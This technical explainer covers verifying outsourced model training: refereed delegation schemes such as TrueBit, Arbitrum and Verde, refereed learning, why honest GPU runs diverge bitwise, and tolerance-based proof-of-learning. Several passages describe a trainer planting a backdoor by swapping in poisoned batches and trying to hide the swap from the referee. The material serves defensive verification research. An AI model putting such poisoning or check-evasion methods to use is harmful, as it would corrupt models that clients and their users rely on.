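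In TrueBit, auditors pick tasks at random. With an average of five honest auditors per task, the chance that at least one checks a false result is over 99%. This works in a busy market, but a client with one huge job can't count on it. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops TrueBit's jackpots and has several parties do each task. Each must submit a result, so a lazy party can't stay silent.

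Deposits are better suited to other problems, such as a trainer disputing its own result under a second name to collect the reward. TrueBit pays the winner at most half of the loser's deposit, so the trainer would lose money. Arbitrum uses deposits to discourage delay. In October 2024 it held about $3.4 billion of users' money, and a week's delay would have cost users $3.27 million in interest at 5% a year. It recommended a deposit of 3,600 ETH (about $9 million at the price it used) for posting a claim, and smaller deposits at later stages of a dispute. It estimated that an attacker must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend.

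A deposit can't deter someone who stands to gain more than they would lose. Teutsch and Reitwießner concede that TrueBit provides no way to determine what a false result is worth to an attacker outside the system. A backdoor poses the same problem, because its value to the trainer may be unrelated to the price of the training run.

Deadlines handle parties who stop responding, but they don't make anyone check the work. They also have to give an honest party enough time to respond. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party in a BoLD dispute needs to make at most about 60 moves during a week in which Ethereum adds around 50,000 blocks. Training would need a much longer deadline. If a run took two months, an auditor with the same hardware would need another two months to repeat it, unless the auditor worked alongside the trainer or split the run at the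 trainer's checkpoints and replayed the pieces in parallel.

Arbitrum has suggested "attention challenges" that would reward participants for showing that they checked. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests for this purpose. For a single large training job, it is probably simpler to order two runs and require a hash from each trainer. A trainer that did no work then has nothing to submit, as long as it can't copy the other trainer's hash.

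Collusion is still a problem. Kong (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, designed payments under which two parties both answer honestly and the client does no checking. But the result assumes that each party maximises its own payoff, which isn't true of one company trading under two names, or of two trainers that agree to share the proceeds of a backdoor.

### Choosing the better of two models

A referee can also help a client who has two finished models and wants to know which is more accurate. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) give the example of two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. The client, or "learner", gets help from two competing provers, at least one of which is honest.

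In the simplest version, the learner draws random inputs, and the provers report each model's predictions and the true answers. If the provers disagree, the learner picks one disputed value and checks it directly, which takes at most one experiment. It then accepts the other values from whichever prover was right about that one. This check corresponds to the replayed step in a training dispute.

The general guarantee is that, with high probability,

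error of the chosen model ≤ α × (error of the better model) + η

The simple version leaves some additive error η, which a more elaborate protocol removes. For right-or-wrong predictions on uniformly random inputs, α can be 1 + ε for any ε above zero, still with only one check of a true answer. If the better model is wrong on one input in a million and ε is 0.1, the chosen model is wrong on at most 1.1 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need an enormous number of inputs to detect such a small difference, so the provers help the learner sample from the inputs on which the two models disagree, in a way that lets it confirm the sample is fair. For other kinds of error and other distributions of inputs, α rises to 3 + ε.

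With this precision, the provers' work may grow exponentially with the length of the input. Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol with purely multiplicative error can avoid this, assuming that certain well-known problems are as hard as most researchers believe.

Refereed learning's guarantee concerns average accuracy, whereas a training dispute is about whether a trainer followed the specification. A backdoor with a rare trigger adds almost nothing to the average error, so the learner could well choose a backdoored model over an honestly trained one. If both models have backdoors, the learner is certain to choose one of them. A referee who replays the disputed step would reject a trainer that departed from the specification, even if its model were more accurate. However, refereed learning doesn't require a specification or matching bits, so a client can use it to compare models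 whose training nobody recorded.

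## Narrowing a training dispute to one operation

The halving game ends with the referee replaying one step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed the game for ordinary processor programs, in which a step is a single machine instruction that changes a few bytes. A training step is much bigger. For a model with 8 billion weights, the referee would have to download a training state of about 96 gigabytes and then run a forward pass, a backward pass and an update, which take even more memory than the state. Neither a client with little hardware nor a smart contract can do this.

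The trainers could instead translate the whole run into processor instructions and play the original game over those, which would make each step tiny. But they would have to execute the instructions one at a time on a virtual machine (a simulated processor), losing the parallel hardware that makes training affordable.

### Agatha and opML

Researchers first dealt with this problem for inference, which means running a finished model on an input. *Agatha* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) dropped the virtual machine and used the graph with which software such as PyTorch already represents a network. Each node is an operator, such as a matrix multiplication, and the connections carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The two parties first search the graph for the operator where their results diverge, and they can run the network at full speed during this search. They then list only the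 individual additions and multiplications inside that operator and search for the first one in dispute. A smart contract on Ethereum carries out that one arithmetic operation.

Searching in two stages saves a lot of memory. One inference with VGG16, an image classifier, involves 186 operators but about 30 billion basic operations, and listing them all would take more than 600 gigabytes. Agatha's changes slowed inference by 3% on average, whereas Zheng and colleagues estimated that a virtual machine like Arbitrum's would make it 620 times slower. A dispute that reached the contract cost about as much as 86 simple Ethereum payments.

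*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) keeps a virtual machine but uses it only for the last stage, after the parties have found the disputed operator on ordinary hardware. The virtual machine can address at most 4 gigabytes of memory, and a Llama model with 7 billion weights takes up about 26, so the machine fetches each piece of data by its hash when an instruction needs it. The paper also sketches a game for training, in which the parties find the disputed training step, then the operator, then the instruction, but it reports no experiments with this game. Zheng and colleagues left training to future work.

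In both systems, honest parties must get identical results. Both rely partly on fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, so the order of a sum doesn't matter. Gensyn built Verde, the first of these systems designed for training. The company's *Verde Verification System In Production* argues that fixed-point numbers cover too narrow a range for training. This objection is probably too sweeping, since Gensyn later used 8-bit integers for the matrix multiplications when training Open-1B.

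### Phase 1: finding the training step

Verde first finds the step where two trainers diverge, then the operator within that step. The halving game would also find the step, but it requires the trainers to produce a hash for any midpoint the referee picks. If a run with an 8-billion-weight model again has 80,957 steps, saving every state would take 7.8 petabytes, and hashing every state, at 15 seconds each, would take two weeks.

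In Verde, each trainer saves only N evenly spaced checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, both trainers send the referee all their checkpoint hashes, and the referee finds the first mismatch. The trainers then re-run training from the last checkpoint they agree on up to the mismatch, saving up to N new checkpoints along the way. They repeat this until the checkpoints are one step apart. Verde doesn't use binary search because N is at most about 100, and sending 100 hashes at once is quicker than exchanging several rounds of messages.

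Here is the search with N = 20, if trainer B swapped the batch in the step from C₃₀₀₁ to C₃₀₀₂:

| Stage | Steps each trainer runs | Steps between checkpoints | Last match | First mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 80,957 | 4,048 | 0 | 4,048 |
| First replay | 4,048 | 203 | 2,842 | 3,045 |
| Second replay | 203 | 11 | 2,996 | 3,007 |
| Third replay | 11 | 1 | 3,001 | 3,002 |

The referee needs four rounds of hashes, compared with 17 for halving, and does no training. Each trainer replays 4,262 steps, or 5.3% of the run. B has to repeat its swap during these replays, or its new hashes would not match the ones it already sent.

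The replay cost follows from a geometric series. Each stretch is 1/N as long as the one before, so the share of the run that a trainer repeats is at most

S = 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

Multiplying both sides by N gives NS = 1 + S, and therefore

S = 1/(N − 1)

For N = 20 this is 1/19, or about 5.3%, and for N = 100 it is 1/99, or about 1.0%. A trainer that saved only the midpoint of each stretch would be using N = 2, and by the same formula could have to repeat as much as a whole run.

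More checkpoints mean less replaying but more storage. For Llama-8B, with four bytes per number, the costs are roughly these:

| Checkpoints | Share of run replayed | Storage, weights only | Storage with Adam's values | Time to hash the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 640 GB | 1.9 TB | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB | 25 minutes |

Arun and colleagues report that the weights alone take a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100. But a trainer also needs Adam's values to resume a run exactly, so the larger storage figures are the realistic ones for full training. Several terabytes of disk still cost little compared with training a model of this size, and a trainer can compute the hashes during the run.

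### Phase 2: finding the operator

The referee now has one hash for Cᵢ, which both trainers accept, and two conflicting hashes for Cᵢ₊₁. To narrow the dispute further, Verde represents the whole training step as a graph.

A model file usually describes only the forward pass. Verde adds the operators of the backward pass, which standard software can derive automatically, and those of the optimizer update. It also adds nodes that load the weights, the optimizer values and the batch. Some connections run from a forward operator to its backward counterpart because the backward pass reuses tensors from the forward pass. The parties all sort the graph into the same order, with every node after the nodes whose results it needs.

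Each trainer replays the disputed step and makes a record for every node, containing:

- the nodes that supply its inputs and the nodes that use its outputs
- the operator and its settings
- the hash of each input tensor
- the hash of each output tensor

Each trainer hashes its records and sends the referee the list of hashes. The referee finds the first position where the two lists differ and asks both trainers for the full record at that position. The records are short because they contain hashes of the tensors instead of the tensors.

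A cheater might at this point send a list that misrepresents its original computation. If a checkpoint hash covered only the weights and optimizer values, as a single block of data, B could redo the disputed step honestly and send the correct list of records. The two lists would then be identical, and the referee would have no disputed operator to examine.

Verde prevents this by defining the hash of checkpoint Cᵢ₊₁ as the Merkle root of all the node records from the step that produced it. These records include the hashes of the updated weights and optimizer values, so the root still commits the trainer to the new state. The referee computes the root of each list and checks that it equals the hash the trainer gave in phase 1. Since the two roots differ, the lists must differ too. A trainer can also use a short Merkle proof to show that a particular tensor belongs to a checkpoint.

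The drawback is that a trainer has to hash every tensor that enters or leaves a node in a checkpointed step, including intermediate results. The hashing times in the table above cover only the weights and optimizer values, so hashing everything takes longer.

### What the referee checks

The two records at the first mismatch can differ in three ways.

If the trainers' records name different operators, settings or connections, at least one record describes the wrong graph. The referee looks up the node in the client's specification and rejects the trainer whose record doesn't match. This check requires no arithmetic from the referee and would catch, for example, a trainer that skipped a layer or changed the learning rate.

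**Wrong input.** The records describe the same operator but give different hashes for one of its inputs. The referee can again settle the dispute without running any part of the network. If the input is a weight or an optimizer value from the start of the step, the referee asks both trainers for a Merkle proof that their tensor is part of Cᵢ. Both have accepted the hash of Cᵢ, so only the trainer with the right tensor can produce a proof. If the input came from an earlier node in the same step, the referee asks for that node's record. The trainers agree on every node before the first mismatch, so they are bound to the same record, and the referee checks which of the two hashes it lists as an output.

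In a wrong-output dispute, the trainers' records list the same operator and inputs but different results. This is the only case in which the referee has to compute something. It gets the input tensors from one of the trainers, checks them against the agreed hashes, runs the operator, and compares the hash of the result with the two claims.

Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computation and communication of a whole step. If that is still too much, the parties can split the operator into smaller ones. According to Arun and colleagues, the largest operator in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention layers. It splits into matrix-vector products, each needing only dozens of megabytes of memory.

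### A swapped batch

Phase 1 has traced B's cheating to the step from C₃₀₀₁ to C₃₀₀₂. The honest trainer, A, used the batch the specification assigns to this step, while B used a batch with poisoned documents. Both now send their lists of node hashes.

The lists first differ at the node that loads the batch. A's record contains the hash of the agreed batch and B's contains the hash of the poisoned one, so this is a wrong input. The batch doesn't come from Cᵢ or from an earlier node, so the referee checks it against the specification. It hashes the agreed batch, finds that the result matches A's record, and rejects B without running any of the network's operators.

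Arun and colleagues assume that the referee has access to the training data. A referee that has only the data's Merkle root could ask each trainer for a Merkle proof of its batch. The proof must also show the batch's position, or B could pass the check with a batch from elsewhere in the dataset.

B might try to hide the swap by recording the hash of the agreed batch at the loading node while training on the poisoned one. The next operator looks up a vector for each token in the batch. If B records the poisoned batch as the input to this lookup, the referee checks it against the loading node's record and finds that the input is wrong. If B records the agreed batch instead, the lookup's recorded output will be wrong, and the referee can discover this by doing the lookup itself.

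B could copy the honest values for more nodes, but as in the halving game, this only moves the first mismatch further along, because B's list must still lead to the root it gave in phase 1.

### Conditions and costs

At least two trainers must each do the full run, so the client pays for at least twice the computation even if nobody cheats. A dispute adds the replays of phase 1, which are a small part of the total. As in any refereed delegation, at least one trainer must be honest, and Arun and colleagues warn against relying on trainers that share a data centre.

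The referee needs the specification to judge a disputed graph or batch. Having it is easy for a client acting as its own referee, but harder for a smart contract, which can't hold a large dataset and would have to work from commitments. Ethereum also has no built-in floating-point arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues left an Ethereum version of their referee to future work. Zheng and colleagues built an Ethereum contract that imitates floating-point arithmetic using integers, but it handles only one basic operation at a time. A contract acting as Verde's referee would therefore probably need a third phase, in which the trainers narrow the dispute from an operator to a single addition or multiplication.

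The most demanding condition is that the referee and all honest trainers get the same bits. Otherwise, two honest trainers with different GPUs could get different results and end up in a dispute. The referee would run the operator on its own hardware and reject any trainer whose result didn't match, so it could reject one or both of them. To avoid this, Verde relies on RepOps, a companion library of operators that give the same bits on different hardware. In the 2025 paper, RepOps worked only for runs on a single GPU. The paper's experiments measure how much RepOps slows down a model, but not how long a complete training dispute takes.

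### What Gensyn has deployed

Arun and colleagues announced Verde as part of a global market for computing power, in which developers could train large models on anything from a data centre to a MacBook. The products Gensyn has since built on Verde are for running and evaluating models.

Gensyn names one product that uses Verde, a system called Judge, in which a language model grades the answers of other models. Judge was first used in a game where models bet on the answers to reasoning problems. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* explains that several providers run the same grading job, and Verde finds the operator responsible if their results differ. Judge's compiler may split or merge operators to make the model run faster, so it labels each one with the node it came from in the original graph, which lets the parties still trace a dispute to the right node.

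Gensyn's *What is Delphi?* describes a prediction market in which people bet on which AI model will do best at a task. On Gensyn's test network, the market used Verde for its scoring step. Gensyn (2026) announced the launch of Delphi on 22 April as a broader market that uses "verifiable AI models" to decide outcomes. Both versions rely on a trained model's judgement, which is inference. Refereed delegation is much easier here because running a grading job twice takes very little compute compared with training a model twice.

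Another Gensyn product, the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), uses RepOps but does not need a referee. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes how it issues a receipt with each output that binds the output to the model, the prompt and the settings. Anyone who doubts the output can run the whole job again and compare the results. In November 2026, Gensyn's developer documentation described REE as a tool for inference with models of up to 72 billion weights. It listed RL Swarm, an earlier test-network project for distributed training, as archived, with no official swarms running.

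Gensyn proposes a variant of Verde for training that avoids paying for two complete runs. One trainer does the full run and saves checkpoints, and a second party repeats only one randomly chosen interval between them. A trainer caught cheating would face a penalty much larger than its fee. With 20 intervals, a trainer that swaps one batch has a 95% chance of escaping detection, so deterring it would take a penalty more than 19 times what it stands to gain.

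Gensyn has also trained a real model, Open-1B, in a run that outsiders can check. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the state after every step, which took about six seconds each time, and published the hashes. Their auditors replay whole steps using RepOps instead of playing Verde's game to find a disputed operator. Gensyn's published accounts of Verde, Judge and Open-1B don't describe a referee settling a dispute between two trainers over a training run.

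## Why two honest runs give different bits

Verde's referee rejects any trainer whose result doesn't match its own, so the method is fair only if honest parties get identical bits. They often don't on ordinary GPUs, even with the same code, data and seed. Most mismatches come from rounding, but some come from random numbers, the order of the data or faulty chips.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a *significand* that holds its leading digits, and an exponent that sets its scale:

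value = ± significand × 2^exponent

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Nvidia's GPUs multiply matrices, describes four number formats, each with one sign bit.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 |

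The significand normally starts with a 1 that the format doesn't store, so FP16 has 11 significant bits, or a little over three decimal digits. Neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart just above 1 and 32 apart near 65,504. When a result falls between two neighbours, the processor rounds it, usually to the nearer one.

Because of this rounding, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of a sum can change its result. Badash and colleagues add 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16:

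(65,504 + (−65,504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

In the second line, −65,504 + 1 should be −65,503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the processor rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 is lost. Most sums are less extreme and differ only in their last bits, but one changed bit is enough to change a hash.

Neural network computation consists largely of long sums. Each entry in a matrix product may add up thousands of terms, which can be ordered and grouped in very many ways. The order and grouping used is called the *reduction order*, and variation in it accounts for most of the differences between honest runs.

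Some causes change the result between runs on the same machine, while others matter only when the machine changes. Donaghy and colleagues therefore call a computation *deterministic* if it gives the same bits each time on the same machine and configuration, and *bitwise reproducible* if it also gives those bits on different hardware. A trainer can repeat a deterministic run exactly, but an auditor with another GPU model may still get a different hash.

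### Changes of order inside one GPU

A GPU adds up a long list by splitting it among many threads that run at the same time. One way to combine their results is atomic addition, in which each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that these additions happen in the order the threads arrive. That order depends on scheduling and memory read delays, so two runs on the same GPU can give different results.

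Atomic additions are common in the backward pass of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. A similar problem affects scatter-add, an operator that adds values to positions given by a list. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of training at ByteDance, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran scatter-add repeatedly on the same inputs and got varying outputs.

If the threads combine their results in a fixed order, the outcome no longer depends on timing. It still depends on the *kernel*, the program that carries out an operation on the GPU. Suppose a kernel adds eight numbers. With two threads that each take four, the grouping is

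(((x₁ + x₂) + x₃) + x₄) + (((x₅ + x₆) + x₇) + x₈)

With four threads that each take two, it is

((x₁ + x₂) + (x₃ + x₄)) + ((x₅ + x₆) + (x₇ + x₈))

Both versions use seven additions and are deterministic, but they can round differently. The second is faster on parallel hardware because its longest chain of dependent additions has only three steps. For 4,096 numbers, the longest chain can have anywhere from 12 to 4,095 steps.

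Programmers rarely choose how the additions are grouped. An *autotuner* times many versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. A matrix multiplication can have thousands of versions, which differ in how they divide the matrices into tiles and how many threads they use. Yang and colleagues note that the autotuner can't identify which versions give bit-for-bit identical results. Two trainers with the same GPU model could therefore end up with different kernels because one version ran slightly faster on one machine. Some settings, such as how far ahead a kernel loads its data, don't change the order of the additions.

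Even an unchanged kernel can produce different bits after a driver update, because some GPU programs come in an intermediate form that the driver translates into machine code when it loads them.

Batch size can also change the bits. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel based on the dimensions of the matrices, using rules that Nvidia doesn't publish. For small batches, a library may split each sum into pieces to keep the whole GPU busy, which changes the grouping. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a model with 7 billion weights, where changing the batch size, GPU count and GPU generation moved accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

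The training specification fixes the batch, but an auditor whose GPU has less memory may have to split it into micro-batches and add up their gradients (how sensitive the error is to each weight). This changes the sizes of the matrices and the grouping of the gradient sum.

### Changes of order across GPUs

A large run also divides its sums between GPUs. In data parallelism, each GPU processes part of the batch, and the GPUs then add their gradients together. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications, and context parallelism splits long inputs. In each case, a GPU computes a partial sum and usually rounds it before passing it on.

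*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) gives an example of this rounding's effect. Suppose one GPU's exact partial sum is 16,777,217 (2²⁴ + 1) and another's is −16,777,216. The true total is 1, but FP32 can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216, so the computed total is 0. Dividing the same terms differently among the GPUs might preserve the 1. If an auditor uses four GPUs to check a run that used eight, the rounding will therefore happen at different places.

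The GPUs combine their partial sums in a *collective* operation such as all-reduce, which gives every GPU the total. Nvidia's library for these operations, NCCL, chooses an algorithm based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. If a network card fails or bandwidth drops during a run, the layout can change and NCCL may regroup the additions. Zheng and colleagues ran one training configuration on five network layouts and found that the losses, which measure the model's error, differed between layouts.

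According to Donaghy and colleagues, ordinary data loaders produce a different batch order when the number of data-parallel workers changes. Two runs on different numbers of GPUs can therefore train on different examples at the same step, which is a much larger discrepancy than rounding causes. A specification that gives only a seed and the name of a data loader doesn't fix the order of the data.

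### Other differences in instructions and random numbers

Two chips can also give different results for a single expression. Many processors can calculate a × b + c with one instruction, called a *fused multiply-add*, which rounds only at the end. Separate multiply and add instructions round after each step. For example, suppose a processor calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits. The exact product is 1.5129, so the fused version gives 0.0029. The separate version first rounds the product to 1.51 and then gives 0. Compilers for different hardware fuse operations in different cases, and the programmer may not know whether a given expression was fused.

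Chips also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero. Numbers below a certain size (about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ in FP32), called *subnormal* numbers, can be stored only with reduced precision and are slow to compute with. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, whereas Nvidia's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.

Random numbers cause larger differences. Training uses them to set the initial weights, to shuffle the data and often for dropout, which switches off randomly chosen values during a step. A CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU use different generators, so the same seed produces a different sequence on each. On an Nvidia GPU, the numbers can also depend on how the generator divides its work between threads. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch's function for drawing normally distributed random numbers was not deterministic for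 long inputs, even with a fixed seed, and wrote their own version of dropout to avoid the problem. If two runs drop different values, their results immediately differ by more than any reasonable tolerance for rounding error.

### Undocumented matrix units

Nvidia's GPUs do most of their matrix multiplication on circuits called Tensor Cores. One instruction can multiply two 16 × 16 matrices and add the result to a running total. The IEEE 754 standard specifies how to round a single addition or multiplication, but Tensor Cores combine many of these operations in ways that Nvidia only partly documents. A program can therefore produce different bits on another GPU even if its own code is fully deterministic.

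Badash and colleagues show this with a short dot product in FP16:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 + (−65,504) × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The two large terms cancel, so the true answer is about 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0.

Researchers fed specially chosen matrices to two generations of Tensor Core to work out how each adds its products. Ampere, used in the A100, adds the first eight of 16 products to the running total in one stage, then adds the other eight in a second. Hopper, used in the H100, adds all 16 to the total in one stage. During the addition, Ampere keeps 24 significant bits and Hopper keeps 25.

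Suppose the first two products are 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, the ninth is 2⁻²⁰, and everything else is zero. On Ampere, the large products cancel in the first stage, and the second stage adds the small one to zero. Hopper aligns all the products with the largest one before adding, so the small one falls below the lowest bit kept and is lost. Based on these findings, Ampere would return 2⁻²⁰ and Hopper would return 0.

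This doesn't explain the gap between the A100 and the L40S. The L40S belongs to a third generation, Lovelace, which Badash and colleagues found to have the same structure as Ampere.

Chips from different manufacturers add further variation. Several vendors follow the public specification for MXFP4, a recent format that stores each number in four bits. The specification defines the values a number can take. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, and each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, times that scale. Rhyner and colleagues point out that it doesn't fix how chips must order, round or accumulate sums, so two compliant chips can return different bits.

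### How the differences grow

Training feeds each result into the next step, so a difference in the last bit doesn't stay there. As a rough model, suppose every step multiplies the existing difference between two runs by g and adds a new rounding difference ε. After n steps, the difference is

dₙ = ε(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

Suppose each training step multiplies the existing difference between two runs by g and adds a new difference ε. If g is below 1, the total difference levels off. But if g is 1.01 and ε is 6 × 10⁻⁸, about the size of a rounding error in FP32, the difference after 1,000 steps is roughly 0.13. Real training doesn't have a constant g, but the example shows how tiny errors can grow large enough to notice.

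Srivastava and colleagues measured this growth in 2024. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on three Nvidia GPU types: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They used the same software version and seed throughout and switched on the libraries' deterministic settings. Runs on the same GPU type matched exactly, but the weights from different types drifted further apart as training went on. Models trained on different GPU types can have similar overall accuracy but give different answers on individual inputs.

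They also compared this drift with the effect of shuffling the data differently. Changing the GPU moved the final model's weights a distance of 1.1 on average, while changing the data order moved them 133.2. A client who doesn't mind which order the trainer uses would hardly care about the drift, but a check that compares hashes would fail after either change.

Newer number formats make the problem worse. Rhyner and colleagues split Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion weights, across four GPUs instead of two. Before any training, they checked how often this changed the model's most likely next token. Under MXFP4, 18 times as many tokens changed as under BF16. Repeated runs on two GPUs matched bit for bit in each format, so the change of layout caused the differences. MXFP4 is probably more sensitive because the values it can represent are far apart. If one machine computes 2.499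 and another 2.501, the format rounds these to 2 and 3.

They then trained the same model with MXFP4 on an AMD MI350X and an Nvidia GB200, from identical starting states and with identical batches. With the vendors' ordinary matrix multiplications, the losses already differed at the first step. Across 200 steps on educational web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13%. On computer code, the figures were 1.19% and 20%.

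Changing the number of GPUs partway through a run had a similar effect. An ordinary MXFP4 run matched its one-GPU reference for 40 steps, then diverged on the first step after moving to four GPUs. Its loss later differed from the reference by as much as 4.2%. Runs that stopped and resumed on one GPU still matched, so checkpointing was not the cause.

### What deterministic modes promise

Most libraries offer a deterministic mode, but its guarantee is narrow. PyTorch's mode replaces operators that might vary with deterministic ones and reports an error if none exists. It also turns off tuning for some kernels. The guarantee covers only one release of PyTorch on one platform. Intel guarantees identical results from oneMKL, its math library for CPUs, only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads all stay the same. Intel warns that fixing the instructions can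 more than halve the speed.

Neither promise extends to another GPU model, and even on the same hardware a different batch size can change the result. Rhyner and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model 32 general-knowledge questions in BF16 with PyTorch's deterministic mode on. Repeating a question in the same setup gave the same answer each time. But when they put the questions in batches of four, three of the 32 answers changed, and when they also split the model across four GPUs, seven changed.

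The slowdown from deterministic training varies a lot. In Rhyner and colleagues' timings on AMD GPUs, BF16 training was about 2% to 45% slower in deterministic mode, depending on the model and setup. Zheng and colleagues report a difference of less than 0.01% at ByteDance, but engineers there also fixed the order of communication and rewrote some kernels, in addition to switching on the available settings.

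Deterministic training helps a trainer repeat a step to find a bug, and it suits audits on an identical machine. When the auditor uses different hardware, it removes only some of the causes of differing bits.

### Honest hardware faults

Two runs can differ even if the software is fully deterministic, because chips sometimes calculate wrongly. Engineers call a wrong result with no error message *silent data corruption*. The cause may be a manufacturing defect that testing missed, or wear.

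These errors are rare on any one chip but common in large runs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ByteDance used during 35 million GPU-hours of language model training, including jobs on around 10,000 GPUs. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

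Earlier reports give similar figures. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one silent corruption incident every week or two while training Gemini, and six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3. Meta's count excludes errors that didn't stop the run. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that about 1,000 per million chips in Google's fleet cause silent corruption.

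Most of the incidents Lei and colleagues found did not trigger the usual checks for infinite or undefined values. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that error counters, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. A chip that passes when new can also become defective later, and 40% of the faults appeared about a year after installation.

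The errors often don't recur when someone repeats the calculation. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the share of replays that reproduced an error ranged from 100% on some GPUs to one in 100 million on others. In one case, engineers ran the same training ten times from one checkpoint. The loss jumped unexpectedly in six runs, at different steps, and they eventually traced the jumps to a defective GPU.

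### Blaming an honest trainer

Suppose one of an honest trainer's GPUs gets a matrix product wrong at step 3,002 and then works normally. The error enters the weights, and the later hashes no longer match those of a correct run. In a dispute, Verde's referee would find the faulty operator, compute the right result and rule against the trainer. Rejecting the model would be right, because the training didn't follow the specification. But a client who took the ruling as proof of cheating and kept the trainer's deposit would be punishing the trainer for a hardware error.

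The honest trainer might not reach the disputed operator. Verde requires both trainers to replay part of the run from a checkpoint. If the fault doesn't recur, the honest trainer will compute the correct state, and its new hashes won't match the ones it sent before. A trainer that had tampered with the step could stay consistent by repeating the tampering.

The auditor's or referee's GPU can also make a mistake and cause a correct run to appear wrong. A second replay on a different machine would usually reveal this, because a healthy machine would agree with the trainer. Any failed check is therefore worth repeating before accusing anyone. But if the trainer's GPU was at fault, every correct replay will contradict the trainer, and repetition can't show whether the trainer cheated.

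The kind of mismatch offers some evidence of whether the trainer cheated or its hardware failed. A trainer that used a different dataset or learning rate can't easily blame a multiplication error. If both sides agree on the operator and its inputs but not on the output, the cause could be a hardware fault or tampering, and a cheating trainer could try to pass off a substituted result as a fault. The number of altered weights isn't enough to distinguish the two, because an error early in a step can spread to every weight through the gradients.

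Larger jobs should expect more incidents. At the rate Lei and colleagues observed, a week of fine-tuning on 64 GPUs would have about a 0.6% chance of an incident, while two months on 10,000 GPUs would have about seven incidents. If a single mismatch cost the trainer its deposit, an honest trainer would lose it on almost every run of the larger size. A fairer contract might require the trainer to redo the work from the last correct checkpoint, and penalize only repeated or clearly deliberate departures.

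Trainers can reduce the risk by checking for faults before they publish their hashes. The ByteDance detector slowed training by 0.86%. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) repeat the latest step whenever an update looks suspicious. They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Their method is meant to catch harmful errors, so it can miss corruption that looks just like ordinary numerical noise. Such corruption may not harm the model, but it still changes the hash.

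Faults are even harder to recognise if the auditor uses a different setup. Zheng and colleagues compared the losses of healthy runs on 64 and 128 GPUs with those of a 64-GPU run that included a defective GPU. Doubling the number of GPUs changed the loss more than the defect did. An auditor who sees only that two losses differ can't tell whether a change of layout, a defective GPU or a small amount of tampering caused the difference.

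## Accepting results within a tolerance

The simplest way to handle differences caused by hardware is to accept small ones. The auditor replays part of the run, measures how far its result is from the trainer's, and accepts the trainer's result if the distance is below a fixed tolerance. Both parties can keep their own hardware and run it at full speed. The tolerance has to be wide enough to accept an honest trainer's results from any hardware, but too narrow for a cheating trainer to exploit.

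### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check workers who each do part of a training job. The trainer saves its weights as a checkpoint every k steps and records its settings and which examples it used. The auditor calculates how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints. For each pass through the data, it replays the segments with the largest moves, because honest updates tend to be small. It accepts a segment if the replayed weights are within a distance δ of the saved ones.

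The threshold δ must be larger than the honest error and smaller than the distance between two models trained separately. Jia and colleagues measured both for ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. When they replayed single steps, the error was at most about 0.1% of the distance between separately trained models. When they replayed the whole run with the same initial weights and batches, the error was 96% of that distance. Deterministic settings reduced this to 57% but lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point, and they did not reduce the error for the larger ResNet-50. The auditor therefore has to restart from saved checkpoints.

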